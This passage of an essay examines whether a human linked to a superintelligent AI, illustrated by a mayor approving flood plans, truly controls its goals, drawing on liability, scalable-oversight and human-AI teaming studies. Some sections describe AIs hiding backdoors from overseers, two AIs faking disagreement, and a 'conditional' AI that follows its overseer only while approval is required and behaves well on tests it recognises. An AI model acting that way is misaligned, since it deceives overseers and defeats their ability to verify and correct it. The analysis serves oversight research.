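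Second opinions work less well with AIs than with doctors. A patient learns something from a second doctor because that doctor is about as competent as the first, trained somewhere else and has nothing to gain from the operation. Suppose each of two advisers overlooks a bad plan 10% of the time. Both will overlook it only 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if the second adviser is a copy of the first. AIs from different companies would probably fall somewhere in between, because developers train them with similar methods and on much of the same text. Consulting them would still help the mayor, since a disagreement between two superintelligences would be an excellent reason not to sign yet.

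Liability has to work differently for an AI because it owns nothing that a court could take, so the law has to choose which people should pay. Buterin considers users, the companies that deploy an AI, and its developers. He sees most merit in holding users liable, because it would encourage them to use AI as an extension of human thought and to avoid systems that act independently. In a linked system the user is the mayor. Liability would give her a powerful reason to be careful about a plan, but it would not help her understand it.

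Aghion and Tirole report that some legal specialists want liability to depend on real control, so that a superior would bear more of it when she oversees fewer activities. By that standard, a mayor who nominally supervises a million decisions should bear little. The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would make whoever deploys an AI liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own, whether or not anyone was at fault. If a case depended on intent, the court would consider what the AI intended. The essay's reason is that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm is fully responsible for it.

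This version works better than the others for a superintelligent AI, because it puts pressure on a company before the mayor sees a plan. But no company could pay for a drowned city, and once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one costs it nothing more. Buterin also concedes that liability would not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. And although liability can make a company want an AI with a high α, the company's engineers would still need to know how to build one.

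Human experts are also easier to govern because they aren't far more capable than the people they serve. A bright patient could become a surgeon in about fifteen years, and there are plenty of surgeons to check one another's work. A superintelligence might have no equals except other superintelligences, so anyone the mayor already trusted would be much less capable than the system she wanted checked.

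### Weaker judges and stronger AIs

The mayor could still use a weaker AI as her inspector. Alignment researchers study this as scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than the supervisor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to measure how well it works.

The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games in which one model tries to deceive another. In Debate, a judge hears one model argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that its opponent has hidden in a program. The other two games are Mafia, a party game in which some players lie about whose side they are on, and a war game. The researchers rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. A gap of 400 points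 means the stronger side should win about ten contests out of eleven.

Engels and colleagues then used the results to estimate how oversight would fare if people built it up in stages, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
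|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The chances fell further as the gap grew. All the overseers were AI models playing short games, and a real inspector would have more time and better tools. But the gap between a trusted overseer and a superintelligence could be far more than 400 points.

Debate may have come out best because one strong model argues against the other, so the judge only has to follow the case against an answer, not find it. The mayor could similarly have a second AI attack each of the eight plans. She would need some assurance that the two AIs were really opponents, since both could benefit from agreeing on a plan that suited them and faking a convincing disagreement.

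As a rough illustration, we can substitute these success rates for *E* in Aghion and Tirole's formula. With the badly matched AI, an overseer that succeeds 10% of the time raises the mayor's expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.19, and one with the success rate from Debate raises it to about 0.56. Either overseer would help her more than the link that made her ten times as likely to understand the plans, and she could read its verdict on an ordinary screen.

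## What happens when people work with an AI that is better at the task

Nobody can yet test how well a person would judge a superintelligence's plans, but many experiments have paired people with an AI that is somewhat better than they are at a narrow task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. These experiments give a fairly good idea of what a human adds when the task has a correct answer, but show much less about tasks where the correct answer depends on what the human wants.

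### A hundred experiments on human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together, so the researchers could check whether the team beat the person alone and whether it beat the better of the two alone.

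On average, the teams beat the people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which means the average team did better than about 74% of people without an AI. But the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two partners working alone, so using only the stronger partner would usually have produced a better score.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both of them, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations over the better one. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both outcomes, because its designers used the same interface and drew on the same pool of participants for different tasks:

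| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, the AI made 27 mistakes per hundred pictures and the team made 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's mistakes. With the hotel reviews, the team made 31 mistakes per hundred, four more than the AI alone. People may have corrected some of the AI's errors, but they changed more of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at knowing when to overrule it.

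Many researchers have tried to help by having the AI explain its answer or state how confident it is. On average, neither made a significant difference. This is discouraging for Buterin's proposal, which relies on such explanations, although the AI systems in these experiments were much worse at explaining themselves than today's.

The kind of task mattered more. When choosing from a fixed set of options, as the mayor does with her eight plans, the teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. When creating something, such as text or an image, they did 0.19 better. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creative work, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. That difference gives some support to Buterin's idea of involving the mayor while the AI is still drawing up the plans.

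Vaccaro and colleagues think that teams might also do better if the AI handled only the parts of a task at which it is clearly superior. Just three of the experiments divided the work this way beforehand, and their average gain was too uncertain to mean much. The suggestion is sensible for present systems, but a superintelligence would be clearly superior at nearly every part, so the mayor would have very little to do except say what she wanted.

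The experiments could not measure the value of that contribution. A hotel review is fake or genuine regardless of what the participant wants, so human wishes do not affect the score. They would matter if a company that sold fake reviews had trained the AI. Having a person in the team might then be worth losing four points of accuracy, provided that she could spot the fake reviews the AI wrongly labelled genuine. Vaccaro and colleagues say that it can make sense to compare a team with the human alone when the AI does not fit human values.

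### Chess after the programs improved

All these experiments date from before mid-2023, and an AI's advantage can grow quickly. Chess offers a longer history. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, without computers, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. Kasparov explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. If every city had a superintelligence, a mayor's cleverness might likewise no longer make much difference.

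In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of humans and machines. Kasparov reported that teams of humans and computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs running three computers won, knocking out grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to a better process for working with the machines. People who believe that a human with an AI will always beat an AI alone often cite his story.

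That belief no longer fits chess very well. Programs became far stronger, and in 2017 one playing without a human won a freestyle event ahead of the human-computer teams. One event proves little, and the best evidence since then probably comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. Nearly all top-level games now end in a draw, so what a person adds to a good program is rarely enough to beat an opponent who also has one.

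The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because both sides have human help. Also, neither a person nor a machine can do better than draw against a chess opponent who makes no mistakes, and the programs may already be close to that standard. Flood planning surely has more room for improvement, though it isn't obvious that a human would find those improvements.

Teams of people and computers could still beat the best chess programs eight years after IBM's Deep Blue defeated Kasparov in 1997. This is encouraging, because it means people can remain useful for some time after a machine overtakes them. But chess also suits Yampolskiy's bottleneck argument unusually well, because its rules fix the goal and the human doesn't have to supply it.

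### Accepting wrong answers

To correct an AI, a person has to notice that it is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how often people do this, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

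In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted about 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

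People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. People with a chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without one.

Access to the chatbot did not make people worse off overall, since these two results average to 51%. The chatbot was right about half the time, slightly more often than people were by themselves. But people had trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They overruled it about 20% of the time when it was wrong and about 7% of the time when it was right.

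If people overruled a much better AI at the same rates, and it gave 99 right answers in a hundred, they would reject about seven of the right answers and have a one-in-five chance of catching the single mistake. The team would make about eight mistakes, while the AI alone would make one. People would presumably learn to overrule such an AI less often. They would then reject fewer of its right answers, but would be even less likely to catch its rare mistake.

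Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, in which a person hands a sum to a calculator but stays in charge of the reasoning. In an interview for Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes surrender as adopting the AI's decision as one's own "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". This lack of recognition is an interpretation, because accuracy and confidence scores cannot show whether people mistook the AI's answers for their own. But if Nave is right, people can lose track of who did the thinking even when the AI is in a chat window, and the kind of interface Musk wants would make it harder still to keep track.

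People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to. Circumstances also had some effect. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the second experiment had 485 participants and gave half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done. Money and feedback made people more willing to overrule the chatbot when it was wrong, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

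A careful person can check the answer to a puzzle, but Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi used questions that nobody can reason out. They asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose an AI model that usually got these wrong, so that it would not make sense to rely on it. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the share of people willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% when the AI was available. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for accuracy raised accuracy only to 16%.

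If both percentages are shares of all the answers, outright wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. This result is especially worrying for the mayor because, when she can't judge a plan, her best response is often to say so and refuse to sign until she gets better evidence. An AI that always has an answer seems to make people less likely to do that. The participants had little at stake, though, and someone responsible for a city might be more willing to admit ignorance.

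Experience with an AI might teach people how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some had an assistant that argued for the right answer in the early conversations, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. A final conversation showed how much influence the assistant had gained or lost.

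When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that information, they could not tell the two apart. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, a difference Jones and colleagues do not treat as meaningful. People generally trusted the AI from the start and lost that trust only when they had evidence against it. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, they relied on the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

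People found most of the questions hard, and the conversations lasted at most five minutes. A mayor would know her AI for years, but until a great storm tested its plans, she would be in roughly the same position as the participants who got no feedback. She would also have to be wary of flattery, the tactic that Jones and colleagues found most often accompanied successful persuasion.

### A brain interface with a copilot

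None of these experiments involved a brain-computer interface. The engineer Johannes Lee and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built the nearest thing to a linked system that researchers have tested in some detail. They added an AI "copilot" to an interface that needs no surgery. According to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people tried it, one of them paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and software translated the recording into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm.

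Such recordings are noisy, so a person who relies on them steers rather badly. The copilot's task was to work out where the person was trying to go and help them get there. This is feasible because most everyday movements have a target. Once someone decides to pick up a particular cup, there are only a few sensible ways to move the arm.

In the cursor task, the person had to move the cursor to one of eight targets around a circle and keep it there for half a second. The copilot was a small neural network trained by trial and error, over 1.2 million steps, to move the cursor towards the likely target. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the copilot improved the paralysed man's performance almost fourfold. The other three participants improved about twofold.

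The division of control is easiest to see in the second task, which involved moving four blocks to four crosses on a table. The participant steered the arm, and software handled the grasping and releasing. According to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), image-recognition software used a camera to locate the blocks and crosses. The arm came down as it approached a block and grasped it automatically once it was within an inch of the block's centre. It released the block in the same way when the participant steered it to a cross.

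In one version of the task, participants had to move a single block to a single cross. Without the copilot, they had to make the arm hover over the right spot, and they often missed. The supplement gives the number of successes:

| Participant | Attempts with each method | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| First unimpaired participant | 32 | 10 | 25 |
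| Second unimpaired participant | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 32 | 12 | 30 |

Overall, the success rate rose from 22% to 65%. With the copilot, the paralysed man still failed in most of his attempts, but he could move all four blocks in about six and a half minutes, which he could not do without it. The researchers tested two other paralysed people for a day but left them out because the software couldn't read their attempted leg movements well enough. The results therefore describe only people for whom the interface already worked.

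This is a small success for the defenders of linked systems. Unlike in the hotel reviews, the machine needed the human, because the arm could move blocks by itself but had no way to determine which block to put where. If each cross takes one block, there are 576 possible ways to order and place the four, so choosing among them takes about 9 bits. Over six and a half minutes, that is one bit every 43 seconds. The human's contribution was tiny, but without it, an arm choosing at random would have got the sequence right about once in 576 tries.

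Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, recommend much the same division of labour. They want humans to keep control of goals and value judgements and leave large-scale calculation to the AI, with each side limiting what the other can do. They argue that safety has to come from the design of the whole pair, because AI is already becoming part of how people think. But they also say such pairs outperform full automation only to the extent that the partners complement each other. The partners in the block task complemented each other because the human had information that the machine could not get any other way.

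Even so, the researchers chose the goal by telling participants which blocks to move, so the trial measured how well a pair carries out an instruction. The participants could also see every block and cross and judge the outcome at a glance, which made the task easier to supervise than the mayor's flood plan.

The trial also includes a mild example of a copilot misreading its user. During four of the paralysed man's seven attempts at the longer task, the software used a stricter rule. It scored each possible goal, based partly on the direction of his movement, and acted only on the goal with the highest score. Twice it failed to release a block when the arm was over the right cross, and once it picked up the wrong block. Each mistake delayed him by 5 to 18 seconds. He could see at once that something was wrong, which is the sort of feedback Jones and colleagues found people need.

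A more ambitious interface would have to infer wishes about more than objects on a table. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts. A decoder trained for hours on one person's brain scans can only paraphrase the words that person has in mind, and only if the person cooperates. They also warn that users cannot easily observe how a system interprets their brain signals. In the UCLA trial, the arm's movements made the interpretation visible. If an AI misunderstood how the mayor felt about the marsh, she might see no sign of the error.

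Sangjoon Lee, another member of the UCLA team, says in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) that such a device could let paralysed people do daily tasks that now require constant help from caregivers. He is right to call this a gain in autonomy, even though the user hands over some control. A man who no longer directs each movement of the arm may have much more say over his day. Handing over control to a more capable AI could also be worthwhile, as long as he doesn't care about the details he gives up.

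### The patient whose chatbot suggested carrots

The copilot helped people move things, while Grok has helped Bradford Smith reply in conversation. Smith, a Neuralink patient, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and cannot speak. In 2025 MIT Technology Review described how he uses his implant to control a computer. Grok drafts possible replies, and the computer speaks the one he chooses in a synthetic copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Grok suggested a bouquet of carrots, and Smith chose that reply.

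Grok came up with the joke, but Smith decided to make it. He is much like the mayor with her eight plans, except that he can judge his options completely. He knows the friend and what he finds funny, so he can tell in about a second that the carrots will do. The chatbot can be quicker than he is, and sometimes wittier, while he still makes the decision.

Spelling out a sentence with a brain-controlled cursor takes Smith much longer than picking one from a list, so if the list contains something close to what he meant, he has a good reason to accept it. Over a day of conversation, this could add up to many small compromises. A faster implant would reduce the pressure to compromise by making it easier for him to write his own sentences. Musk's argument for bandwidth works well here because Smith already knows what he wants to say and has trouble getting it out.

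Smith's case offers less support for linking people to a superintelligence, because the mayor has trouble understanding the plans, not announcing her choice. It is also one man's experience, not an experiment, and nobody seems to have measured how often he would have said something different with more time.

### Who leads the laboratories' research

AI companies provide evidence from harder work, although they are reporting on their own products. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is partly an AI's assessment of how much AI does.

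OpenAI said the same month in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's report on the announcement, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, adds that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

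The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's is about who leads the work, and OpenAI's is about how often people step in. OpenAI's figure also covers only tasks that succeeded. Some of those may have succeeded because a person intervened, and the figure leaves out any tasks that failed because nobody intervened or because the help came too late.

Both companies describe AI doing a growing share of the thinking while humans still decide what that thinking is for. This is some evidence that the arrangement can work, at least when researchers can mostly check the AI's results. Anthropic's figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so today's division of labour may not last.

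It would help to know why people intervened. A researcher might step in because an agent can't find a bug, or because it has spent hours on a question the researcher doesn't care about. Better agents will need less help with bugs. They may also get better at guessing which questions researchers care about, but researchers would still have to notice when a guess was wrong.

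## How to tell whose goals the linked system has

An AI that serves a mayor faithfully and one with other goals could both offer her eight sensible plans. To tell which she has, she might ask whether its ideas feel like her own, or whether it has become part of her mind. She could also check whether the outcome changes when what she wants changes, and whether she still approves of the result after thinking it over.

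### Feeling like the author

Musk expects the AI's ideas to feel like the person's own, and he may be right. But that feeling would be evidence of whose idea it was only if people's sense of having done something usually matched what they had done. Psychologists have found ways to make the two differ.

In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published an experiment called I Spy. A student and the researchers' secret accomplice sat facing each other with their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse, like a Ouija board. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys, stopping every half minute or so. The student heard music and a word, such as "swan", through headphones. The accomplice let the student choose where to stop on most rounds, but on four rounds the accomplice steered the cursor to a particular toy and stopped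 it there. After each stop, the student rated how much he or she had intended it.

The students rated their intention at an average of 52% for the forced stops, only slightly less than the 56% for the free ones. They claimed more intention when they had heard the toy's name one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer their own authorship from clues. People feel that they caused an event if they thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits the event, and they see no other likely cause.

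The result is rather fragile. The accomplice could not always force the stop, and only eight of the 51 students had usable ratings at all four timings. In *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, Reimer (2020) points out that the students' hands were on the board the whole time, so the students may have helped to push it even during the forced stops. When asked how much they had intended a stop, they may have taken this to mean how much their hands had contributed. If so, they misjudged their share in a joint movement, and the experiment shows nothing about whether thoughts cause actions.

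Reimer's objection works well against Wegner's larger claim that conscious will is an illusion, but it makes little difference to the mayor. In a linked system, her brain signals and the AI's decisions would also produce actions jointly, and she would want to know her share. In a later experiment, a computer replaced the human partner. Either the participant or the computer could have stopped a square moving on a screen, and participants claimed more credit when the researchers had put the stopping position into their minds beforehand.

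People also make the opposite mistake and credit others with what they did themselves. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of a person with a communication disorder at a keyboard. Many helpers believe that the other person is writing, but tests have shown that the words come from the helpers. Wegner and a colleague produced a similar effect by asking students to sense a partner's tiny finger movements and answer easy yes-or-no questions on the partner's behalf. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly and gave the partner 37% of the credit, even though the partner could not hear the questions.

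An AI that turns noisy brain signals into sentences is in much the same position as the helper at the keyboard. If it guesses most of a sentence, the patient and her family may both think the sentence is hers.

The neuroscientist Michel Desmurget and his colleagues reported more direct evidence in 2009. They stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. A current in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients feel that they wanted to move a limb or their lips. When the researchers increased the current, patients believed that they had moved, although recordings showed no activity in their muscles. A current in the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' limbs or mouths move, but the patients firmly denied that they had moved.

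So a device with write access could produce the feeling of intending something, at least for simple movements. Nobody has shown that electrical stimulation can make someone feel they devised a flood plan. But the AI might not need to stimulate that feeling directly, because a closely merged interface would provide Wegner's clues in normal use. The mayor would think of a tidal barrier just before the order went out. The order would match her thought, and she would not see what the AI had done to produce either.

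A person's sense of whether a decision is their own still has some value as a warning. In everyday life people mostly do what they were thinking of doing, so if a decision suddenly felt foreign to the mayor, she would have good reason to investigate. Feeling that the decision was hers would be much weaker evidence that it was. Urban worried in Wait But Why that a hacker could use a brain interface to change someone's vote, and that the voter would simply feel strongly about the candidate.

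### Otto's notebook

A defender of linked systems may reply that Musk's point doesn't depend on whether the AI's thinking feels like the mayor's own. If the AI is part of her mind, then its thinking is hers.

The best-known defence of this idea is *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. A woman called Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, he believed it before he opened the notebook.

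Clark and Chalmers did not think that every handy object is part of someone's mind. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it without checking. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were unsure whether this was necessary. An implanted AI would be at least as available as the notebook, and the mayor would probably trust it as readily. But it would have reached most of its conclusions without her ever considering them, so she would not have accepted them as Otto accepted his entries.

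Clark applied the idea to today's AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and other materials, so it is natural to do the same with AI, as long as they learn when to trust it. Gutoreva and colleagues go further in their paper on AI as part of the self. They say people treated AI first as a tool and then as a social partner, and should now treat it as a working part of an individual's cognition. They borrow from the biologist Michael Levin the idea that a self extends over whatever region it can measure and act on, so the self's boundary can change. An implant would enlarge that region.

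Even if all of this is correct, the AI wouldn't necessarily acquire the mayor's goals by becoming part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers suggested that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might hold some of that person's beliefs about which meals they like, and perhaps even some of their desires. The waiter could do this very well and still have his own reasons for recommending the fish, such as needing to sell it before it goes off. If somebody forged an address in Otto's notebook, the notebook would remain as much a part of his life as before, but he would walk to the wrong street.

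Even processes inside a person's own brain can work against her goals. Some brain injuries cause alien hand syndrome, in which one hand may undo the buttons that the other has just done up, though the patient's own brain is moving both.

Whether something belongs to a mind depends on how the rest of the mind is connected to it and uses it, which doesn't settle what goals it has. If the mayor's AI is misaligned, counting it as part of her mind means that part of her mind is misaligned. This would not make the AI any safer, though it could matter in court, since deleting the AI might then count as injuring her and not merely as damaging her property.

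Gutoreva and colleagues do not claim that it would, since they want safety to come from the design of the whole pair. They also warn that a user who always has an explanation available can keep the illusion of understanding while losing the ability to check where the explanation came from. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework.

They do suggest a way to measure how closely a person and an AI are joined, which is to calculate the mutual information between their decisions over time. This would show how much the mayor's decisions reveal about the AI's. But mutual information is symmetrical. If *M* stands for her decisions and *A* for the AI's, then

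*I*(*M*; *A*) = *I*(*A*; *M*).

If the human and the AI agree about everything, the figure is the same whether the AI follows her or she follows the AI. To find out which one follows the other, someone has to change what one of them wants and see what the other does.

### Changing what the mayor wants

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven included a similar idea in their 2018 account of meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Their second, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and can accept moral responsibility for it.

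Neither condition requires a human to press the button, and pressing it is not enough to satisfy them. The mayor's signature would not give her meaningful control if the eight plans ignored her reasons. Tracing looks very hard with a superintelligence, because she would not understand it and its developers would understand it only in part. Tracking is more promising, because an AI could respond to her reasons even if she did not know how.

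In the mayor's case, tracking means that the AI's actions change when her reasons and wants change. If she loves the marsh, the AI should plan around it, and if a report on mosquitoes later changes her mind, the plans should change too. They also have to change in the right direction, since an AI that always did the opposite of what she wanted would respond to her just as reliably. Tracking differs from obedience because the relevant reasons include moral ones. If the mayor lost her temper with the council and wanted to flood its car park, an AI that didn't do it would still be under human control.

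*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops a formal test along these lines. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it as well as a plumber could. But if the pipe were wider, the plumber would bring a larger plug, while the rock would stay the same size. Watching the rock would not reveal this difference, so someone would have to change the pipe to find it.

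Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it was heading only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

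A mouse that always goes right may be after the cheese, or it may just have a habit of turning right. To find out which, an experimenter can put the cheese on the left nine times in ten and give the mouse time to learn this. If it now heads left, the location of the cheese was part of the reason for its behaviour.

The same method can separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it uses as a means. Suppose the experimenter ensures that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, then changes how slippery the ice is. A mouse that cared about its position only because of the cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. If it keeps adjusting, it must care about where it ends up for some other reason.

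Another of Kenton and colleagues' examples is a common design for AI systems in which one component rates the possible actions and a second picks the action with the highest rating. Only the first component responds to changes in the outside world. If its ratings stay fixed, the second will pick the same action whatever else changes. A mayor who had given up judging plans for herself and always chose the AI's top-rated plan would be in the same position as the second component. Even if the river doubled in size, she would choose differently only if the ratings changed. She would make every choice, but the pair would pursue whatever the ratings measured.

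The method groups decisions into agents by the goals they serve, so it counts a human and a robot with exactly the same goal as one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error and hope to correct it. The error bears on Musk's hope of becoming one being with the AI, because a defender of linked systems might call it a merger. But the merger would result from the shared goal, not the speed of the connection. If their goals differed, the method would still count a human and an AI as two agents, even if the link between them were instantaneous.

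### An AI that follows her only while it has to

An AI might follow the mayor's wants because it values her getting what she wants, or because nothing gets built without her signature. To compare the possibilities, imagine three AIs. The loyal AI always plans according to her wants. The fixed AI never does, and always plans to clear the old town because that gives the smallest repair bill. The conditional AI also prefers the smallest repair bill, but follows her wants as long as it needs her approval. This is what each would plan for the old town:

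| AI | She wants it kept and must sign | She wants it cleared and must sign | She wants it kept, but the AI can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | Keep | Clear | Keep |
| Fixed | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Conditional | Keep | Clear | Clear |

If the mayor wants to keep the old town, she can easily catch the fixed AI by noticing that all eight plans demolish it. But the loyal AI and the conditional AI behave identically whenever her signature is required, which is always the case in a city where every contractor waits for it.

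More experience does not help. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her AI is loyal, a 30% chance that it is conditional and a 20% chance that it is fixed. These numbers are invented. Over the years she changes her mind a thousand times, and each time the AI changes its plans to suit her. This rules out the fixed AI, so the chance that hers is loyal rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%.

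She could have reached 62.5% after the first clear case. She will probably feel much surer after a thousand successes than after one, but the other 999 add no evidence, because the conditional AI was just as certain to pass them as the loyal one.

A conditional AI is also plausible. In another of their examples, Kenton and colleagues consider an agent whose decisions a human can override, and note that the agent would generally do worse if it ignored what it knew about how the override worked. A capable AI with its own goals would therefore probably take the mayor's veto into account, for example by proposing only what she will accept.

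The causal test shows what evidence is missing. To get it, somebody would have to make construction independent of the mayor's approval, make sure the AI knew this, and then see whether its plans still changed when her wishes did. The loyal AI would continue to follow her and the conditional AI would stop. But this would give a superintelligence real power to act alone before anyone knew whether it was loyal, which is what one would most like to avoid. Pretending to give it that power would work only if the AI were fooled. The test also assumes that the AI knows about each change and responds to it as well as it can.

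If a conditional AI recognised nine out of ten staged tests and behaved well during those, a single pass would raise the mayor's 62.5% only to about 65%. Ten passes would raise it to about 83% if the AI's chance of recognising each test were independent of the others. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, because an AI that can spot one staged test can usually spot the next.

The history of the AI might offer some help, since it does not require fooling anybody. Kenton and colleagues observe that a thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. They think the same is true of most AI that learns by trial and error. The finished system does not adapt, but training in a different world would have produced a different system. (Today's chatbots can often adjust to a change that somebody describes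 to them, so this seems less true than it was in 2022.)

The mayor could therefore ask the developer whether the AI's training would have been different if people like her had wanted something else. If the developer graded the AI's practice plans on repair costs alone, the training would have been the same, which is a bad sign. If residents graded the plans, that is a better sign, though a conditional AI might also have learned to please residents while they supervised it.

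### When the link changes her mind

The mayor may find all this testing excessive. She will live in the city afterwards, and if she thinks it over carefully in ten years and is glad of what she and the AI have built, it may seem perverse to tell her that the goals were not hers.

Endorsement on reflection is probably the best test people have in their own lives. It allows a smoker to disown the craving he keeps giving in to, and a doctor to accept as her own an ambition that began with her parents. But it works only if the person's judgement is reasonably independent of whatever she is judging. An AI linked to a mayor could make her city match her wants by changing the city or by changing what she wants, and the second may well be easier. Tracking has the same weakness, because her wants and the AI's plans would agree in both cases.

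People already have this worry about the systems that recommend videos and posts. A system rewarded for clicks might push users towards extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict. In 2021 Tom Everitt and co-authors proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, found that this can fail. If developers build the model from records of past clicks, those records reflect how people respond to what the system shows them. The system can then still adapt its recommendations to the way users change their minds, even though its designers believed they had removed the incentive.

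Experiments suggest that an AI can shift people's opinions without arguing with them. In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it to favour one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had also moved towards it.

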